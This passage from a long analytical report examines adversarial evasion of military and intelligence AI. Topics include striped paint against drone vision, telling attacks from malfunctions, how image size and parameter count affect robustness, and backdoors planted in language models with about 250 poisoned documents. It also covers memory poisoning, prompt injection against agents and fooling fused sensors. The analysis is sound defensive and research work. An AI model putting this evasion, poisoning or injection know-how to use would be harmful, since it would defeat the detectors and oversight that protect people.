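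Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* are more sceptical. They point out that navies developed such "dazzle" camouflage in the First World War to mislead optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works on entirely different principles. This is a good reason not to expect the paint to work the way dazzle was meant to, but it does not rebut Humphreys's explanation, which depends only on the pattern being unfamiliar to the model.

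The effect of paint also depends on the sensor. Defense Express noted that paint does not affect the thermal cameras many drones carry (SOFX, 2026). Newdick writes more cautiously that infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths.

People still take part in the strikes, and they can easily recognise a striped truck. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. An operator of the American-made Hornet drone reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack itself. Paint could therefore still protect a truck by keeping the software from flagging it, particularly if one operator supervises several drones. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group, says that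 remote operators still fly the drones used in battle, which limits what paint can achieve for now.

None of these accounts compares how often drones detect striped and plain trucks. Counting strikes would not show whether the stripes reduce detection, because the striped trucks may drive on different roads or at different times. A proper test would involve filming both kinds of truck on the same road with the same drone.

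The evidence that a simple disguise can affect machine vision is somewhat better. Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its parked aircraft around August 2023. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that such tyres make it hard for many vision models to recognise a plane. She gave no figures, but her command was using such models.

Unlike the evasions in the earlier arithmetic, the trucks' stripes are not known to have been calculated from a model's gradient. A crew can also invent a new pattern in an afternoon, so A can be short without any automation. D was short too, because the paint is so conspicuous that photographs reached Ukraine through social media within days. The contest therefore depends mainly on how quickly developers can update their models and crews can repaint.

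Developers need not wait for thousands of photographs if they can train on artificial images, for example by adding stripes to pictures of trucks they already have. Newdick mentions such digital training but doubts that it could easily cover an unlimited variety of patterns. Moore has warned that programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain little once the next one appears. Newdick also suggests that developers could train drones to hunt for the paint itself, since a striped truck looks unlike anything else on the battlefield.

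Both sides are still changing their methods. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist, reports that some Russian drones now carry similar markings, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors. It also quotes Brave1 as saying that Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia. Brave1 has an interest in saying so and has published no supporting figures.

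### Telling an attack from an error

Striped paint on a truck is almost certainly an attempt to hide it, but a subtler evasion may look exactly like an ordinary model error. The intelligence service then has to decide how to respond without knowing whether the error was caused deliberately.

Suppose a model that normally misses 10% of vehicles misses all five at a border post one morning. Before investigating, the analysts put the chance of deliberate evasion that day at 2%. Evasion would make the model miss each vehicle with 80% probability. If ordinary misses are independent, the chance of missing all five without evasion is 1 in 100,000, and the analysts should be more than 99% sure that they have found an attack.

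If fog also makes the model miss 80% of vehicles on one day in twenty, it could explain five misses in a row, and the probability of an attack drops to about 29%. Analysts who forgot about the fog could therefore accuse an adversary with near certainty when fog had probably caused the misses.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe report commissioned by the British foreign ministry, analysed five scenarios. It found that states can miscalculate and mistrust one another because it is difficult to tell a malfunction from an attack and to identify who was responsible. If a country uses the same communications for its conventional and nuclear forces, an attack on the conventional side could also accidentally disrupt nuclear command and lead to escalation.

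The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is less inclined to treat these dangers as new. Its report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios developed with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It argues that the vulnerabilities military AI creates do not differ in kind from existing cyber risks, although their consequences grow as armed forces depend more on AI. It also argues that escalation will still depend on the physical damage and casualties an attack causes, and that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold.

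According to both studies, people may struggle to tell interference from a fault. The Atlantic Council adds that the speed and opacity of AI make misperception more likely. The studies disagree less than they appear to, because effects on the ground can drive escalation only after a government has decided what those effects were and who caused them. If a missed convoy leads to a surprise attack, the damage will matter more than the reason for the miss, but even if nothing follows, a government that wrongly suspects sabotage may put its forces on alert. Both studies rely on scenarios and expert judgement, and neither tests its conclusions against a real crisis.

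The comparison with cyber risks is also imperfect for evasion. A break-in leaves traces such as logins and altered files, which investigators can use to identify the intruder, whereas paint on a truck leaves only a wrong score in the service's computers. Evasion is closer to camouflage in this way, which supports the view that the vulnerability is old, but the lack of traces makes interference harder to prove.

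RAND Europe also found that attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence in favour of offence. The timing of the cycle partly supports this, since an evader who searches quickly has an advantage over a service that is slow to notice. But evasion can help either side in a war. A country might hide troops from an early-warning model to prepare an invasion, or hide missile launchers to help it survive one. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) treats hiding against finding as a separate contest from attack against defence in cyberspace. One of its recommendations is that the US military look for ways to use AI in operations that rely on deception.

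Doubts about a model can do harm even if nobody evades it. According to RAND Europe, the perception that a country's AI is vulnerable weakens the credibility of its defence with allies and adversaries. Analysts who lose trust in a model may return to scanning by hand, but they can cover only a small fraction of what the model does. An adversary could exploit this by falsely claiming to have an evasion. An audit could not fully refute the claim, because checking 30,000 discarded items and finding no evasions shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 discarded items is an evasion.

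## Whether more complex models are easier to evade

The systems that intelligence services use have grown from keyword search, like the NSA's VoiceRT, into platforms like Maven that combine many sensors with language models. Whether this growth helps an evader depends on what has grown. A model can have more inputs, such as the pixels of a sharper image, or more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can also accept more types of input, such as photographs together with text, or be part of a pipeline with more stages and tools. These often grow together, but a network can have ten times as many parameters and still work on the same small images.

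A complex system also tends to have a larger attack surface, meaning more points where an attacker can influence its input or behaviour. That does not by itself make evasion more likely. Suppose an older system has two such points and attacks on each work half the time, while a newer one has seven and attacks on each work 3% of the time. An attacker who tries every point once has a 75% chance (1 − 0.5²) of succeeding against the older system and a 19% chance (1 − 0.97⁷) against the newer one. With only one try, the chances are 50% and 3%.

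### More inputs

The linear model in the earlier example had 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01, and an attacker who changed every input by 0.02 shifted the total by 2. The effect on a larger image depends on how the weights change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the weights a network has before training. Developers choose them at random, with a typical size of about 1/√n for n inputs, so that the weighted sum stays about the same size however many inputs there are. If an attacker changes each input by ε, the n changes together shift the sum by

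n · ε · (1/√n) = ε√n

For an image of 100 by 100 pixels this gives 0.02 × 100 = 2, as before, and for 200 by 200 pixels it gives 4. Doubling an image's width and height therefore doubles the effect of the same per-pixel change.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that many standard networks follow this rule at the start of training, regardless of depth or width. The proof does not cover trained networks, or residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers. To test trained networks, the team enlarged the 32 by 32 pictures of CIFAR-10 to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The larger pictures contained no new information, but the gradients still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with them. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of the range from black to white, about a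 fifth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. So the experiment tests how vulnerability grows, but not whether an attack of that size would work in practice.

Adversarial training weakened the effect, but training strong enough to remove it also began to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. In a second test, on about 80,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, hardened networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-sized photographs than on shrunken copies, so extra detail can help a defender who hardens the model.

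Another argument starts from the fact that in a space with many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies close to its edge. A border 1% of the width deep on each side takes up 4% of a square's area but 87% of a 100-dimensional cube's volume. If the region that a model labels "vehicle" has this property, a small change can move almost any image of a vehicle out of it, even if the model never errs on ordinary images. The proofs assume that the images in each class are spread fairly evenly over the space of all possible pixel values.

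Real photographs do not meet the geometric argument's condition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of the space that each class occupies as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The argument guarantees nothing unless πγ exceeds λ, where γ is the mean squared change to a pixel value. With a realistic γ of 0.0001, πγ is about 0.0003. The estimates of λ are rough, because the researchers had too few photographs and filled out each class with altered copies, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the condition to be met.

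Larger images were still easier to attack. The researchers trained 192 networks to identify seeds, dishes of food, or the AI generator that had made a picture. They shrank large images to four sizes, so the content stayed the same. For each task, the table gives the size of the change that fooled the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These figures are converted from the mean squared changes in the study. The change per value is in brightness steps, and the total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

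| Task | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Total change, 64 × 64 | Total change, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Dishes of food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI image generators | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With larger images, the change per value fell in every task, but the total change rose because they have 39 times as many values. Larger images are therefore easier to attack when each change must be faint, but harder when the total change is limited to a fixed amount.

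Image size did not always matter most. On the food photographs, a hardened ResNet-50 (a standard network design) using 400 by 400 pixel images withstood about four times the mean squared change that fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 using 64 by 64 images. But on the task with AI generators, the hardened network on large images failed at about a thirtieth of the change that fooled the ordinary one on small images.

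The number of inputs to the network cannot explain the whole trend either. One of the four designs resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, yet on food photographs the mean squared change that fooled it still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest images. Finer detail in the larger images may have contributed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

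Larger images also make targeted attacks easier. In the same experiments, targeted attacks always needed a larger change than untargeted ones, but the gap narrowed as the images grew.

A truck's owner controls only the pixels that show the truck. In the simple linear model, an owner who can change k of the n inputs can cause a shift of ε · k/√n. A camera three times as sharp multiplies both k and n by nine, which triples the shift. An image that covers nine times as much ground at the same sharpness leaves k unchanged and cuts the shift to a third. Real detectors score one region of an image at a time, so the surrounding ground matters less than in this model. The owner still gains only from extra pixels on the truck, which also give the service a better view of it.

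### More parameters

A network with more parameters can represent more functions, including smoother ones, whose output changes little when the input changes a little. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. An alteration with a total size of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1 if L is 1, and by at most 2.8 if L is 28.

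Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Fitting n examples takes only about n parameters. But if each example has d inputs, and a model with p parameters fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels warrants, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

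MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A model with 60,000 parameters could fit them, but L would be at least √784 = 28. Lowering that minimum to 1 would take about 47 million parameters (60,000 × 784).

The proof is easiest to follow when each example is labeled +1 or −1 at random. In a high-dimensional space, a smooth function stays close to its average value almost everywhere, so the chance that one particular smooth function matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). If a model can represent N different functions, the chance that at least one of them matches is at most about N · e^(−nd/L²). With p parameters, N is roughly e^p. A match is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

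The theorem sets a minimum for L, so it shows that size is necessary for a smooth fit, but not that it is sufficient. Training can still produce a jagged function in a network large enough for a smooth one. For example, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that misclassified every attacked image fits its data well.

The result also assumes that the model trains until it fits the noise, and that smooth functions of the data stay close to their averages, a property called isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and obtains a weaker minimum of √(n/p). In that case, around 60,000 parameters might be enough for MNIST instead of 47 million.

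Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replaced d with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150 for MNIST, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest. With those values, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million, which is near the low end of that range. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the hardened networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

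The theorem behind these estimates concerns a model's fit to its training data, but an intelligence service cares about new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that connect the two. If the noise in the labels has variance σ², no model can have an average squared error below σ² on new data. A model with a training error of R, facing attacks of size ρ, has an error of at most (√R + Lρ)² on attacked training data. With σ² = 0.09, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.04 on attacked training data but at least 0.09 on new data. A smooth model that has fitted the noise can therefore look more than twice as robust on its training data as it is on new data.

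### What happens when models grow

In image experiments, larger networks have mostly been harder to evade. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which deeper networks, wider networks and networks with more pretraining data resisted attacks better. Some of those researchers, including Bartoldson and colleagues, also concluded that scale alone will not solve the problem.

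Howe and colleagues tested two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (500 million to 14 billion), which they trained to classify text, for example as spam or as a favourable film review. Their main attack uses the gradient to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the end of each text.

Without hardening, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Robustness rose steadily with size only on a task that used chat models whose developers had already given them safety training.

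The researchers then used adversarial training to make the models harder to evade. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total because each round took much more.

They also measured, for each size of Pythia model on the spam task, how much more computation an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender used more computation for adversarial training. For every model size, the attacker's computation needed to grow more slowly than the defender's. As a hypothetical example, if the attacker's computation grows as the defender's to the power of 0.6, a defender who uses ten times as much forces the attacker to use only about four times as much.

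The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that with large enough models, attacking could take more compute than defending. This extrapolates from models of at most 12 billion parameters. They also compared only how fast each side's compute grows. An attacker who optimises each text separately needs compute for every text, while a defender trains the model once.

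Larger models were also better protected when the attack changed. After training on attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, they kept most of their protection when the tokens were inserted 90% of the way through, while smaller models gained much less. No size of model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

How much more computation it takes to evade a larger model depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation needed to make chat models give forbidden answers half the time. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of one model, it rose 20-fold for a gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for an attack that uses ready-made phrasings. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a network 14 times as large, so it does not mean that the larger model was 20 times as hard to fool. An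 adversary who attacks a surrogate model instead of the target can avoid the extra computation by choosing a small one.

More parameters give little protection against poisoned training data. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of its data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from teaching a model to overlook convoys. But a service that trains larger models on more public text gives outsiders more places to plant documents without raising the number they need.

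### More types of input

A model that accepts both photographs and text can be attacked through either one. In NVIDIA's attack on PaliGemma 2, an altered picture changed the model's answer to a written question. If such a model can also read text in pictures, words painted on a roof might work as a false label or even as a prompt injection.

Training on text does not make the image side of a model robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested four designs, one of which adds a small classifier to the image half of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Without defences, on food photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, fooling this design took about a third of the mean squared change needed to fool the three networks trained only on images. At 400 by 400 pixels, it was no longer the weakest. CLIP also differs from the other networks in design and training data, so the result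 does not show that the captions made it weaker.

Adding a separate sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, can make evasion harder, because paint does not alter a vehicle's radar echo. This is true only if the attacker has to fool both sensors. If fooling either one is enough, the second sensor gives the attacker another way to evade detection.

### More stages and tools

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers on language-model agents and divides their attack surface into seven layers, including the model itself, its memory, its tools and the other agents it works with. A document that an agent finds in a web search can corrupt its memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. Chu argues that a safeguard at one layer cannot detect an attack at another, so each new component needs its own protection.

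The survey also sorts attacks by how long they take to unfold, which gives 28 combinations of layer and timescale. Seven of them had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. These counts show where researchers have looked, not how likely an attack is to work, and Chu sorted all the papers alone. The success rates quoted in the survey can be easy to misread. One method planted false entries in an agent's memory with 98.2% success, but that figure measures how often entries were stored, and an entry matters only if the agent later retrieves it and acts on it.

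Bethany and colleagues' test of fact-checking pipelines comes closest to a direct comparison of old and new designs. Rewritten claims fooled the older ClaimBuster 97% of the time but the three newer pipelines only 20% to 40% of the time, even though the newer ones have far more parameters and search the live web, which gives an attacker more to influence.

ClaimBuster's 97% overstates the difference. ClaimBuster judged only 61% of the claims correctly before any attack, and Bethany and colleagues counted its "not enough info" replies as errors. An intelligence service could send claims that get this reply to an analyst, and the evasion would then fail.

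The researchers report that a pipeline's resistance to attack correlates with how it finds evidence, how closely it ties that evidence to its judgement, and how accurate it was before the attack. With only four pipelines, the study cannot show much more than correlation. The link with accuracy does not hold among the newer systems, where Verifact was more accurate than ICL before the attack but easier to fool.

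All four pipelines also have the same three stages. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that more capable components are easier to evade, but it cannot show whether adding a stage makes a service easier to evade.

### Three parts, two outcomes

The effect of an added part depends mostly on how the system combines it with the others. Suppose a system has three parts, and an adversary has a 10% chance of evading each one, independently of the others.

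An adversary might have a 10% chance of evading each part of a system, independently of the others. If the parts are a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar, and any one of them can alert an analyst, the adversary must evade all three, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the parts transcribe, translate and search an intercepted call, the analyst misses the call if any stage fails, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Moving from one part to three therefore makes evasion 100 times less likely in the sensor system and 2.7 times as likely in the call system.

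Transfer can break the assumption that detectors fail independently, so three similar networks that examine the same photograph are not three separate obstacles. The table applies three alert rules to three detectors that each miss an altered truck 10% of the time. The middle column assumes that a shared weakness makes all three detectors give the same result in one case out of five, and that they behave independently in the rest. The last column assumes 99,950 images a day without a target, as in the earlier queue, with each detector independently raising a false alarm on 1% of them.

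| The system alerts an analyst if | Evasion, independent detectors | Evasion, weakness shared in one case in five | Evasion, detectors always agree | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any detector flags the image | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% | about 2,970 |
| at least two flag it | 2.8% | 4.2% | 10% | about 30 |
| all three flag it | 27.1% | 23.7% | 10% | about 0.1 |

If the detectors share a weakness in one case out of five, evasion becomes 21 times as likely under the "any detector" rule. Under the "all three" rule, it becomes slightly less likely because the detectors' misses overlap more. The "any detector" rule also produces nearly three times as many false alarms as a single detector, so a service that cannot spare analysts to check them may have to require two detectors to agree.

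The 10% and the one case in five are assumptions, and a service would have to measure its own figures, including how often its detectors fail on the same vehicle. Detectors built on the same pretrained network probably fail together more often, since attacks transferred better between such detectors in the deepfake study. A camera and a radar have less in common, but neither can detect a truck parked in a tunnel.

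Many systems use sensor fusion, which combines the findings of several sensors into one judgement. A single network may do this by adding up the evidence. Suppose the camera contributes 1.4 and the radar 0.8 to the logarithm of the odds that an image shows a truck. The total of 2.2 corresponds to a score of 0.90. If a painted pattern pushes the camera's contribution down to −1.6, the total falls to −0.8 and the score to 0.31, below a threshold of 0.5. The radar's evidence has not changed, and would have given a score of 0.69 on its own and alerted an analyst. The adversary has therefore evaded both sensors by fooling only the camera. If the service can handle the extra false alarms, it can prevent this by letting the radar raise an alert regardless of the combined score.
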